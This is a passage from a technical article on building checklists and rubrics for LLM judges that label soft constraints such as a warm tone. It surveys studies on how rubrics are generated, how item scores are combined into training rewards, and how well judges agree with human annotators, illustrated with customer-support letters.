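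Fine-tuning on expert examples seems to help in other fields too. *RubricRAG* (2026), which tests rubric generators on medical and research questions, reports that models wrote rubrics closer to human ones after fine-tuning on human rubrics than when only prompted, even with a few examples in the prompt.

### How much worse are generated rubrics?

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how a judge's accuracy changes when only the rubric changes. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses, and the judge has to pick the response that people preferred in each pair. Gemini 3 Flash picked correctly in 56.4% of pairs without a rubric, 58.0% with a rubric it had written itself, and 85.3% with a human rubric. All seven judges in this comparison were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own.

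These pairs are harder than usual because Zhang and colleagues sought cases where a worse response seems better, for instance because it is longer or more confident. The gap may be smaller on ordinary responses. Still, the generated rubrics had clear faults. Across five generation methods, they covered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the human criteria. Furuhashi and colleagues found more overlap, possibly because INFOBENCH's instructions state more of their requirements explicitly.

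Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to requirements that an instruction implies but doesn't state. In one of their examples, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it, while the generated one checks the arithmetic at an assumed rate. Audience constraints often work the same way. In another example, a request to explain blockchain to grandparents implies avoiding jargon without saying so.

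The consequences depend on how the developer uses the rubric. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pancreatic cancer, reports that the average score of 22 models rose by 17.9 points when AI-generated rubrics replaced human-curated ones. Yet 18 of the models moved by at most one place in the ranking. Generated rubrics may therefore be good enough for comparing models or responses. But a compliance label is absolute, so if the criteria are too easy, more bad responses will pass.

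### Five ways to generate a checklist

*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), an open-source library, sorts the methods for generating checklists into five strategies. The table adds an example of how each might work at the shop's support desk.

| Strategy | What the model starts from | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The instruction, sometimes with a reference response | The parcel request |
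| Contrastive | Responses of varying quality | Good and bad letters about the parcel |
| Inductive | Feedback or observations from many cases | A year of complaints about letters |
| Deductive | Quality dimensions that experts have defined | The shop's style guide |
| Interactive | Comments that people and models make aloud while grading | Staff talking through which letters work |

The direct and contrastive strategies produce a new checklist for each instruction, while the other three produce one checklist for a whole dataset. Viswanathan and colleagues' candidate-based method is contrastive. A shared checklist suits a shop that wants the same warm tone in every letter, because every label is then based on the same idea of warmth. It suits a training dataset less well, since one instruction may call for sarcasm and the next for sympathy, and the checklist could only include a general question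 about whether the tone matches the request.

Zhou and Tan compared a direct and a contrastive method of writing checklists on 100 pairs of responses with known preferences. GPT-5-mini wrote the checklists and GPT-5 applied them. The direct checklists gave the preferred response the higher score in 75 pairs, and the contrastive ones did so in 70. A difference of five pairs is too small to show that direct checklists are better, but the result doesn't support the advantage that Viswanathan and colleagues found for the contrastive method. One possible reason is that a stronger model can foresee likely failures without seeing examples.

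Furuhashi and colleagues tried six ways of generating checklists with eight judges and found that none was consistently best. When the judges compared two responses, six of the eight did worst without a checklist. When they scored single responses, the best kind of checklist varied by judge. So a developer can't rely on someone else's ranking of methods and needs to test a few with the intended judge.

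### What happens when tone becomes a list of signs

Objective, atomic items work well for requirements such as "explain import duty". Tone is harder to divide up. Suppose a customer tells the shop that a scarf he ordered for his mother arrived the week after she died, and he asks how to return it. The shop instructs the model to "write warmly, for a grieving customer". A model that has to turn this into objective questions might produce four:

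1. Does the letter mention his mother's death?
2. Does the letter express sympathy before it discusses the return?
3. Does the letter explain what will happen next?
4. Does the letter avoid advertising?

One model replies:

> We are sorry to learn of your mother's death. Please accept our condolences. We have approved your return and will issue the refund within five working days. You do not need to do anything else.

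This passes all four items, although it reads like a form letter. Another model replies:

> Please don't worry about sending the scarf back. I've refunded you today. Keep it, or give it to someone she loved.

On a strict reading, this letter fails the first two items, yet many people would find it the warmer of the two. The checklist therefore breaks the "if and only if" condition in both directions, since it passes a barely warm letter and fails a warm one. More items could correct these two verdicts, but the longer checklist would misjudge other letters in the same way. It would still record only which signs of warmth are present, and not how they work together, such as whether the sympathy seems meant for this particular man.

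Observable signs are still worth using because people agree on them. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts annotate 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. The experts answered 21 questions from four frameworks. Their agreement, measured with a weighted kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.77 for how much practical advice the response gave and 0.76 for whether it tried to explore the other person's experiences, but only 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences. Agreement was also low on the question that explicitly mentions warmth.

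However, the framework with the highest average agreement (0.60) consisted mostly of questions about how the other person would feel, such as whether they would feel understood, accepted or cared for. The frameworks covered different conversations, so the texts may account for part of the difference in agreement. But the result suggests that experts can agree on an impression if the question is about the effect on the reader.

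The experts' answers to these questions also overlapped heavily. For eight of the nine questions, answers to the other questions accounted for more than 90% of the variation. The experts may have based all nine answers on one overall impression, in which case a single question would have captured almost as much information.

### One question about tone, or several?

*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues against splitting in general. Scoring the parts of a creative text separately and adding up the scores assumes that the parts are independent, but the tone of a text depends on its other qualities and affects them in turn. In the second scarf letter, "I've refunded you today" would be routine on its own, but the text around it makes it kind. A judge that answers one question about the whole letter can take that context into account.

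Some experimental evidence supports this. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write responses to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practicing lawyers then either scored responses with expert rubrics or chose the better of two. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the choices and 0.150 for the rubrics, and the choices took less than half the time. The gap was much smaller in individual judgments, where the response intended to be better ranked higher in 67% of direct choices and 54% of rubric comparisons.

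The experiment differs from the choice a labeler faces because the lawyers compared two responses when they judged holistically but scored responses one at a time with the rubrics. Comparing may be easier. A comparison also can't produce a compliance label, since the warmer of two letters may still be cold, though it would be more useful for forming preference pairs.

Those who favor splitting reply that nobody can check an overall verdict. *SESSE* (2026), a method that divides judging into smaller questions, rests on this argument. Two judges' verdicts on whether a letter is warm don't show why they disagree, but someone can settle a disagreement about whether it expresses sympathy by rereading the letter, without redoing the rest of the judging.

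Separate questions may also reduce the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the score on everything else. A judge might, for example, call the first scarf letter warm because it is polite and well organized. To reduce this effect, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges one criterion at a time as its main method. But separate questions may not remove the effect entirely. Kumar and colleagues' nine questions could overlap because the experts' overall liking for a response influenced every answer.

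Splitting a judgment into separate items doesn't reliably make judges more accurate. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares splitting with a single holistic rubric for judging whether a reference text supports an answer. On one dataset, the holistic rubric was more accurate for all four judges, by 7 to 16 points. On a second, it led by 2 to 7 points, and on a third, splitting did equally well or slightly better. Factual claims are easier to separate than the elements of a tone, so using more items may not improve labels for warmth either.

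A checklist can include both kinds of question. For the scarf letter, the shop could keep "Would this letter feel warm to a man whose mother has just died?" as one item and use separate items only for requirements that matter whatever the tone, such as explaining the return and leaving out advertising. The tone question could list the observable signs as examples, so that a judge could excuse a missing condolence in an otherwise kind letter. Labels on this question would probably be less consistent than labels on whether the letter mentions the death, but they would be about the constraint the shop wrote.

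## How the judge scores each item and how scores become a training signal

Suppose a model answers the parcel request with this letter:

> Hi Dana, I'm so sorry, your parcel is stuck at customs! They won't release it until the import duty is cleared. I know that's a pain, and we will refund your postage.

The developer's checklist has three soft items: whether the tone is warm, whether a reader who has never heard of import duty could follow the letter, and whether the style is informal. The letter is warm and informal, but Dana won't learn from it what import duty is or whether she has to pay it. Before training on this letter, the developer has to decide what answers the judge can give, how often to ask for them and how to combine them. These choices can change which of two letters the model learns to prefer.

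### Yes or no, or a number

On a yes-or-no scale, the judge would probably fail the letter on the second item. That label is easy to compare with a person's, but a letter full of tariff codes would get the same one. A three-way scale adds "partly", which suits a letter that says why customs is holding the parcel but leaves the key term unexplained. The developer then has to decide how many points "partly" gets. At half a point, a letter that partly meets every item scores the same as one that fully meets half of them and fails the rest.

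A numerical scale allows finer distinctions. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores each item from 0 to 100. The prompt describes five points on the scale, including 100 for an optimal response, 50 for one that meets the basic requirement with notable flaws, and 0 for one that misses the requirement or contains a critical error. It illustrates these points with answers to a request for a vegan meat substitute and an explanation that is both factual and funny. On the item about factual detail, a detailed answer without a joke gets 100, and a joke without facts gets 0.

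These examples should help the judge score only the item in question. But the same prompt opens with three general criteria, including whether the response is as friendly or formal as the instruction requires. A cold letter might therefore lose points on the import duty item too, despite the prompt's later instruction to ignore other qualities.

Finer scores help in GRPO, which learns from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Three equally weighted yes-or-no items allow only four rewards (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1), so if the model writes sixteen letters for one prompt, many will tie. If all sixteen tie, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

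*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 for training small models to answer medical and scientific questions. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings, and models trained with them scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of the two judges, ratings did better in seven of eight. The gains were small, at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

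However, GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings than with true-or-false verdicts in all four of its settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. So a numerical scale may be better for ranking sixteen letters but worse for recording whether one letter complied. The result may not hold for tone, where it is harder to say what separates a 60 from a 70.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested whether the judge should explain its verdict. Training went best in 12 of 16 settings when the judge gave its verdict first and explained it afterwards, although judges often explain first. The advantage was greatest with the weaker judge, perhaps because a mistaken explanation can lead it to a mistaken verdict. Explaining afterwards also usually beat giving the verdict alone. A later explanation can't change the verdict, so some of the advantage must come from the wording of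 the prompt or from chance.

### Asking the same question 25 times

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a judge might give Dana's letter 30 for clarity on one attempt and 50 on the next. Viswanathan and colleagues collect 25 scores for each item and take the mean. If the scores are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the mean of n scores has a standard error of

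standard error = σ ÷ √n

With a standard deviation of 15 points, for example, the standard error is 8.7 points for three scores and 3 points for 25.

This is expensive. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, grading the responses took 92 hours, while training a model on the results took about three. Fewer samples reduced the grading time:

| Scores per item | Hours of grading |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32 |
| 5 | 40 |
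| 10 | 72 |
| 25 | 92 |

Taking 25 scores costs less than three times as much as taking three, probably because the judge processes the instruction and response only once and then produces just a number for each score.

With fewer than 25 samples, the trained models did about as well on IFEval and INFOBENCH, but their gains on FollowBench were less consistent, with significant losses on content and situation constraints. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that stable scores matter most for difficult, ambiguous constraints. They don't list style among the categories that suffered, so five samples might be enough for a developer who mainly cares about tone.

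More samples can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. If the judge counts a mention of import duty as an explanation, all 25 scores will be too high, and so will their mean. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a test of judges on tasks such as coding, makes the same point about repeated votes. Rewriting the item as "Does the letter say what import duty is and who pays it?" would probably help more than another 25 scores.

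### Combining the judge with code

For items that code can check exactly, Viswanathan and colleagues also run a program that returns 0 or 100, and they average its result with the judge's score. Suppose one item requires the phrase about refunding postage. If a letter omits the phrase but the judge misses the omission and gives 90, the item gets 45, although the program alone would have given the correct score of 0.

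Averaging makes more sense when the program is too crude. One example is a request to translate a greeting into Spanish. The program gives 100 both to a correct translation and to a garbled string that mixes Spanish with scraps of other languages. The judge gives the garbled string 0, which lowers its average to 50.

The training results don't show clearly whether averaging judge and program scores helps. When training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model met every constraint in 75.3% of FollowBench instructions with both kinds of score, 73.8% with judge scores alone and 73.6% with program scores alone. When training started from the base version, which has had no instruction training, the model reached 51.7% with both and 55.3% with judge scores alone.

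In VerIF, Peng and colleagues keep the two kinds of check separate, with code for the hard constraints and QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before it answers, for the soft ones. The reward for a response y to an instruction x is

VerIF(x, y) = F( Code(y, C<sub>h</sub>), LLM(y, C<sub>s</sub>) )

where C<sub>h</sub> is the set of hard constraints and C<sub>s</sub> the set of soft ones. Code and LLM are the two all-or-nothing scores, and F is their average in the experiments. Dana's letter should get 0.5, because it doesn't explain import duty. A letter that is also cold and formal would get 0.5 too, because the soft score is already 0.

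QwQ judges all the soft constraints in one pass to save time. Even so, scoring a batch of 512 responses on eight H800 GPUs took about 180 seconds, roughly 80% of each training step.

### Does 48.1% count as reliable?

Peng and colleagues justify this division of labor with their test on pairs of responses. On soft constraints, QwQ-32B scored 48.1%, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (which isn't a reasoning model) scored 45.3%, and programs scored 13.2%. They conclude that advanced models can "reliably" verify soft constraints.

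Whether 48.1% supports that claim depends on how ties were counted. The programs' 13.2% is far below chance, which suggests that most ties counted as errors.

The pairs come from an earlier paper by the same team, *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o wrote eight responses to each instruction, and the team paired one that met every constraint with one that didn't, producing 444 pairs. The paper also tests six reward models, which score responses with decimal numbers and so almost never tie. All six scored above 50% at every level of difficulty. Llama 3 8B, used as a judge, scored about 13%. This is further evidence that ties or unusable answers counted as errors, since the low score is hard to explain otherwise.

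So 48.1% doesn't mean that QwQ is worse than a coin toss. If QwQ gives each response a single yes-or-no verdict, it picks the right one only when it passes the better response and fails the worse one. If it judges any single response correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, then

a² = 0.481, so a ≈ 0.69

On these assumptions, about 69% of QwQ's verdicts on individual responses would be correct, compared with 50% for guessing. QwQ might instead pass every good response and catch only 48.1% of the bad ones. About 74% of its verdicts would then be correct, but it would be a worse source of rewards because more than half of the bad responses would get full marks for their soft constraints.

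The test is difficult because the worse response breaks only one constraint in 264 of the 444 pairs, but the result still doesn't show that the judge is reliable. The models that Peng and colleagues trained with QwQ's verdicts did improve, so a judge can be useful even if it isn't reliable.

### One item at a time, or all together

A developer can ask the judge about the three items in Dana's letter in separate calls or in one joint call. VerIF uses a joint call that returns a single verdict on the whole set, so it doesn't label compliance with each constraint. In the whole-rubric mode of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judge also reads every criterion at once but returns a verdict on each, so each constraint gets its own compliance label.

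*TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much accuracy a joint call loses, using 100 CFBench instances with soft constraints. Three researchers in language processing rated each response on a five-point scale for how well it followed the instruction, and a 4 or 5 counted as a pass. A fourth settled large disagreements. Zeng and colleagues measured each judge's reward precision, the share of its "pass" verdicts that are correct.

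| Judge | All at once (%) | One at a time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.8 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.5 | 83.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3 | 88.7 |

With Qwen3-32B, asking about each constraint separately reduced the share of passes that were wrong from about one in four to one in six. With 100 instances, each figure has a margin of error of several points, so the smaller gaps could be chance, but all four judges improved. These figures measure precision, which doesn't count the good responses a judge rejects, so a judge could improve just by becoming stricter.

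Zeng and colleagues say that judges tend to overlook violations when they assess several constraints at once. Zhang, Li and colleagues found the same tendency in a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. When it assessed all the criteria together, it correctly passed more responses but also missed more failures. It became more lenient at every position in the rubric, and much more so in the early and middle positions than near the end. GPT-OSS-20B's judgments changed much less.

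Models trained on separate verdicts also scored higher than those trained on joint calls in 10 of 16 comparisons, mostly by small margins. One likely reason is that joint calls produced more ties.

Instructions in VerInstruct, the dataset behind VerIF, have nearly five soft constraints on average, so judging each constraint separately would take about five calls per response instead of one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* recommends separate calls or small batches when the budget allows. For soft constraints, separate calls may be a better use of the budget than repeated scoring, because they can reduce the judge's leniency, while repetition only reduces noise.

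### Four ways to compare two letters

Suppose a second letter explains import duty in one plain sentence but is only fairly warm and slightly stiff. The judge scores both letters, and each checklist item has a weight.

| Item | Weight | Dana's letter (A) | Second letter (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | 100 | 95 | 75 |
| Clear to a reader new to import duty | 100 | 40 | 75 |
| Informal style | 50 | 90 | 75 |

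The weighted mean for A is

(100 × 95 + 100 × 40 + 50 × 90) ÷ 250 = 72

and for B it is 75. Other rules give different results from the same scores:

| Rule | A | B | Better letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 72 | 75 | B |
| Plain mean | 75 | 75 | Tie |
| Number of items scoring at least 80 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A |
| Reward only if every item scores at least 50 | 0 | 1 | B |

The pass mark matters as much as the rule. If the developer lowers it from 80 to 50, B meets all three items and A still meets two, so B now scores higher. With the all-or-nothing rule and a pass mark of 80, both letters get 0. A judge that answers only yes or no also has a pass mark, but it is implicit in how the judge decides between the two.

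Viswanathan and colleagues use the weighted mean. Zhang, Li and colleagues also use weights, and in their true-or-false version the reward is the weighted share of criteria that pass. Their formula allows negative weights, so a developer could add a criterion such as "blames the customer" and subtract points from letters that meet it.

Zeng and colleagues take the plain mean of the yes-or-no verdicts on the hard constraints, do the same for the soft ones, and add the two means. A single hard constraint can therefore count as much as five soft ones together. VerIF has the same imbalance because it averages one all-or-nothing score for the hard constraints and one for the soft. In AdvancedIF, He and colleagues set the training reward to 1 if the response meets every criterion in the rubric and 0 otherwise.

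### From scores to preference pairs

Viswanathan and colleagues turn their scores into preference pairs for DPO. They sample two responses to each instruction and keep only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item. Letters A and B might be kept because their clarity scores are 35 points apart, although their weighted means differ by only three. B would then be the preferred response.

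DPO uses only the ranking of the two letters, so the pair doesn't record that A was warmer. Training will make B as a whole more probable relative to A, which could teach the model to explain import duty but also to write a little more stiffly. A developer who wanted to teach clarity without losing warmth could use the item scores to keep only pairs in which the preferred letter scores at least as high as the other on every item.

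Noise can also reverse small gaps between scores. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the true weighted means are 72 and 75, random variation would put the letters in the wrong order about 12% of the time with 25 scores per item and 34% of the time with three. One benefit of the extra 60 hours of grading is that fewer pairs have the wrong response marked as better.

Filtering too strictly can hurt performance. Viswanathan and colleagues compared their filter with one based on the difference in overall score. When they discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, the choice of filter made almost no difference. When they discarded 90%, performance fell sharply with both filters, so the model seems to need some of the closer comparisons.

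### All or nothing, or partial credit

He et al. compared three rewards by training Llama 4 Maverick with each and testing it on AdvancedIF. With an all-or-nothing reward, the model met every criterion in 58.1% of cases, averaged over the benchmark's three categories. With a fractional reward, equal to the share of criteria met, it did so in 53.6%. The fractional reward did better in one category, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, with 64.4% against 56.4%. The paper reports an average of 55.7% for a mixture of the two rewards, but the mixture's three category scores average 52.8%, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. Each result comes from a single training run.

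They suggest that the all-or-nothing reward did best partly because the benchmark uses the same rule. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result, also with all-or-nothing scoring. These experiments trained three smaller models (3 to 7 billion parameters) and tested each on seven benchmarks. Partial credit did better in 17 of the 21 comparisons, though usually by less than two points.

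The difference may come from how often the models succeed. If a model meets each of six constraints with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all six with probability p⁶. At p = 0.8, this is 26%, and a group of sixteen responses will almost always include a success. At p = 0.5, it is 1.6%, and about 78% of groups will contain no success. Every response in such a group gets 0, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. Before this training, Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion on about half of AdvancedIF, so it would rarely have had this problem. Weaker models have it more often and can benefit more from partial credit.

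Partial credit also has a drawback, which Zhang, Yao and colleagues call reward ambiguity. Letters A and B have the same plain mean, but one is unclear and the other is slightly stiff. The reward doesn't indicate which fault the model should correct.

Their alternative keeps the all-or-nothing reward but changes the instruction after a failure. If letter A fails only on clarity, they delete the requirement to write for a reader who has never heard of import duty, then train on the same letter as a success for the shorter instruction. The original failure stays in the training data, so the model can still learn what the deleted constraint required. This method scored higher than both the all-or-nothing reward and partial credit in all 21 comparisons.

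For soft constraints, rewriting the instruction depends heavily on the judge. If the judge wrongly passes a cold letter as warm, the rewritten instruction still requires a warm tone, and the cold letter gets the full reward. Under the ordinary all-or-nothing rule, the same mistake would do no harm if the letter failed another constraint, because it would get no reward anyway.

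## How often judges agree with people

Before training on a judge's labels, a developer needs to know how often they are wrong. Researchers test this by having people label the same responses, but the result depends heavily on how they measure agreement. Most responses meet most of their constraints, so a judge that marks every constraint as met can agree with people most of the time.

### Measuring agreement

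Suppose the shop's staff read 100 parcel letters and find 80 warm and 20 cold. A judge fails eight letters, six the staff found cold and two they found warm. It agrees with the staff on 84 letters, but a judge that passed every letter without reading any would agree with them on 80.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two labelers would reach by chance, given how often each of them says yes:

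kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The staff pass 80% of the letters and the judge passes 92%. By chance, both would pass 73.6% and both would fail 1.6%, so chance agreement is 75.2%. Actual agreement is 84%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.752) ÷ (1 − 0.752), or 0.35. For the judge that passes everything, kappa is 0. Fleiss' kappa makes the same correction for more than two labelers.

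F1 on violations measures how well the judge finds the cold letters. Six of its eight "fail" verdicts are right, a precision of 75%, and it catches six of the 20 cold letters, a recall of 30%. F1 combines these into a score of 0.43. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Kendall's correlation, or tau, compares two rankings by looking at every pair of responses:

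tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

If a judge orders nine of ten pairs as people do and reverses the other, tau is 0.8. Tau suits a developer who uses labels to rank responses, as in GRPO or preference pairs. F1 on violations is more useful to someone who filters training examples, because every missed violation stays in the data.

### A judge that always says yes

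*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 653 constraints from 141 instructions, taken from INFOBENCH and a similar benchmark. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the responses, because a stronger one would have failed too rarely. Even so, people labeled 555 of the constraints as fully met, 33 as partly met and 65 as violated.

A judge that always output "yes" would therefore have an accuracy of 555 ÷ 653, or 0.850. Its F1 would be 0.919 for "yes" and 0 for the other two labels, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.306. The table compares this judge with some real judges. The last column gives the share of constraints on which a judge's verdict changed at least once in five runs.

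| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed in five runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4 |

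Lee and colleagues tested eleven combinations of model and reasoning setting, and only three were more accurate than always answering yes. The small Qwen3.5-4B was almost as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro and more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet ranks first on macro-F1, because it is better at recognizing constraints that a response didn't fully meet.

Only 51 of the 653 constraints concern style, a category that includes tone, formality and suitability for beginners. The scores therefore mostly reflect how well judges check content, and scores for tone alone could be higher or lower.

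### Partial compliance and changing verdicts

All the judges did worst on partial compliance, and most labeled partly met constraints as fully met more often than as partly met. They could make this mistake on Dana's letter, which mentions import duty without explaining it. The judges made these errors despite instructions to be strict and not to reward fluency or overall quality. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 33 partly met constraints.

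This weakens the case for a three-way scale. A developer might add a "partly" label to avoid passing letters like Dana's, but the judge may rarely choose that label when it applies. If training then gives partial compliance the full reward, it does not encourage the model to comply fully.

Lee and colleagues ran each judge repeatedly at a setting that makes its wording vary. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models they tested with and without it, but made three of them less consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, changed its verdict on 2.9% of constraints without reasoning and 14.1% with it. Small changes to the prompt, such as listing the constraints in a different order, also changed between 2.9% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. These prompt changes corrected errors about as often as they caused them.

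*Rubricon* (2026), a project on generating rubrics, reports that GPT-5 mini agreed with itself on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs. That consistency is a good reason not to pay for repeated runs, but it doesn't measure how many of the verdicts were right.

### Finding violations

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. The instructions have 5.4 constraints on average. Some are single requests, some come at the end of a conversation, and some include a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). For each instruction, a single model wrote eight responses, so that they would differ less in general writing quality.

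Two people independently judged each response on every constraint, and a third settled disagreements. Existing scripts checked the constraints that had them. About 75% of the final labels are "followed". Wen and colleagues used the labels to rank responses, counting one response as better only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. For example, if a letter must be warm and include a refund phrase, a warm letter without the phrase can't be ranked against a cold letter with it. After reviewers removed wrong or ambiguous pairs, 9,145 ordered pairs remained.

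A separate group of people did the same task as the judges, to provide a human baseline.

| Judge | F1 on violations | Kendall, item by item | Kendall, overall judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.744 | 0.755 | |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.681 | 0.609 | |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.455 | 0.356 | 0.178 |
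| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.251 | 0.181 | 0.048 |

The last two judges matter most because developers have trained models on their verdicts. VerIF uses QwQ-32B to judge soft constraints, and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* used Qwen2.5-72B to score its checklists. A judge that marked every constraint as violated would have an F1 on violations of about 0.4, since a quarter of its verdicts would be right and it would catch every violation. QwQ-32B does only slightly better, and Qwen2.5-72B does much worse. On constraints that responses met, QwQ-32B has an F1 of 0.865 and Qwen2.5-72B has 0.840, both close to the 0.855 or so that a judge would get by marking every constraint as met.

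The checklist project had Qwen2.5-72B score one item at a time from 0 to 100, whereas Wen and colleagues' judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on all the constraints in one call. The project also used only the differences between two responses' scores. A judge that gives a warm letter 95 and a cold one 80 might pass both if asked for a yes or no, but would still rank them correctly. The training improved models, so the scores must have carried some information. Even so, Qwen2.5-72B's Kendall correlation of 0.181 suggests many of its rankings were wrong.

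Wen and colleagues tried taking a majority vote over five runs with two judges. This raised the Kendall correlation of GLM-4.6, a large open model, from 0.422 to 0.484, but that of Qwen3-32B only from 0.285 to 0.296. Judges did worse on responses from stronger models, probably because these have fewer and subtler faults. A judge that is good enough at the start of a project may therefore become less reliable as the model being trained improves.

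### Style, situation and overall judgments

Wen and colleagues also compared types of constraint, using a correlation that, like kappa, allows for one answer being much more common. Judges generally agreed with people most on numerical and format constraints. They agreed least on style (tone, emotion and genre) and situation (scenarios and personas). Wen and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no verdicts may suit these two types poorly.

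The table's last two columns compare item-by-item verdicts with overall judgments, in which the judge compared two whole responses at a time. Item-by-item verdicts gave better rankings for every judge in the table that has both scores. Reward models, which judge only whole responses, did no better than 0.133.

The comparison favors item-by-item verdicts because Wen and colleagues derived the correct ranking from verdicts on individual constraints and gave the judges a checklist that people had corrected. On single requests, Gemini-3-Flash ranked responses slightly better with overall judgments (0.589 against 0.561). Its overall judgments were worse on conversations and system prompts, where a judge without a checklist has to work out which instructions still apply. In some of these cases, the system prompt and the user's request conflict, and judges often preferred the response that obeyed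 the user, although the benchmark gives priority to the system prompt.

In a more practical test, Wen and colleagues had judges pick the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions. For eight of the twelve models tested both ways, overall judgments picked responses that met more constraints on average than item-by-item verdicts did. GPT-5-mini's picks met 85.7% of their constraints with overall judgments and 83.8% with item-by-item verdicts. One likely reason is that counting yes-or-no verdicts leaves many responses tied for first place. So the evidence supports item-by-item verdicts for compliance labels, which need them anyway, but it doesn't show that they are always better for picking the best response.

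### How far people agree with each other

People disagree about soft constraints too, which limits how well any judge can do. In the TinyJudge study, the three researchers who rated responses to soft constraints also labeled 100 instances with hard ones. Zeng and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 for the hard constraints and 0.72 for the soft ones. Part of the difference may come from the scales, because the researchers rated soft constraints on a five-point scale, which leaves more room to disagree than the pass or fail they gave hard ones.

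In IF-RewardBench, the two annotators initially gave the same answer 92% of the time, but kappa was only 0.67. Both figures can be right if the annotators would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance, which could easily happen if both mostly said yes. Kappa later rose to 0.87 when annotators checked the labels against the responses a second time. But they could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, so the higher figure doesn't measure independent agreement.

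Lee and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88 for their three annotators on a tenth of their benchmark. Few of those constraints concern style, and people probably agree more easily on whether a text has a title than on whether it is polite. The study of empathic conversations showed that even experts may agree poorly when a question explicitly mentions warmth.

Errors in the reference labels also lower a judge's score. *RubricEval* (2026), a test with 3,486 rubric items, some about style, uses labels produced by models. People agreed with these labels on 85% of a sample of 160 items, with a kappa of 0.70. A judge that always agreed with those people would therefore score only about 85% on such items, while a judge that shared the labeling models' mistakes could score higher.

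### Does "warm" have one right answer?

Warmth is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no label needs a cutoff. Suppose two members of the shop's staff rank ten letters in the same order, but one calls the warmest eight "warm" and the other only the warmest five. The Kendall correlation between their rankings is 1, yet they disagree about three labels, and kappa is 0.4. Neither has misread the letters. Whether "warm" is the right label for those three depends on whose cutoff is used.

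He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, argue that a single true rating may not exist for subjective criteria. In one dataset they reanalyzed, three people had rated the conciseness of 1,163 code summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. All three gave the same score to 64% of the Java summaries but only 43% of the Python summaries. In another dataset, six people had rated 400 descriptions of code changes. For nearly half, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

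Researchers often treat the median of such ratings as the truth, which can make a judge look better than people. On the texts that people disagree about most, one rater's score is often far from another's, while a judge that gives middling scores stays fairly close to the median. He, Shan and colleagues tested this by putting a person in the judge's place. On code summaries, that person appeared to have the same advantage over the other raters as GPT-4-turbo had. Over all the texts, the best judges from the original studies scored below people in a fair comparison.

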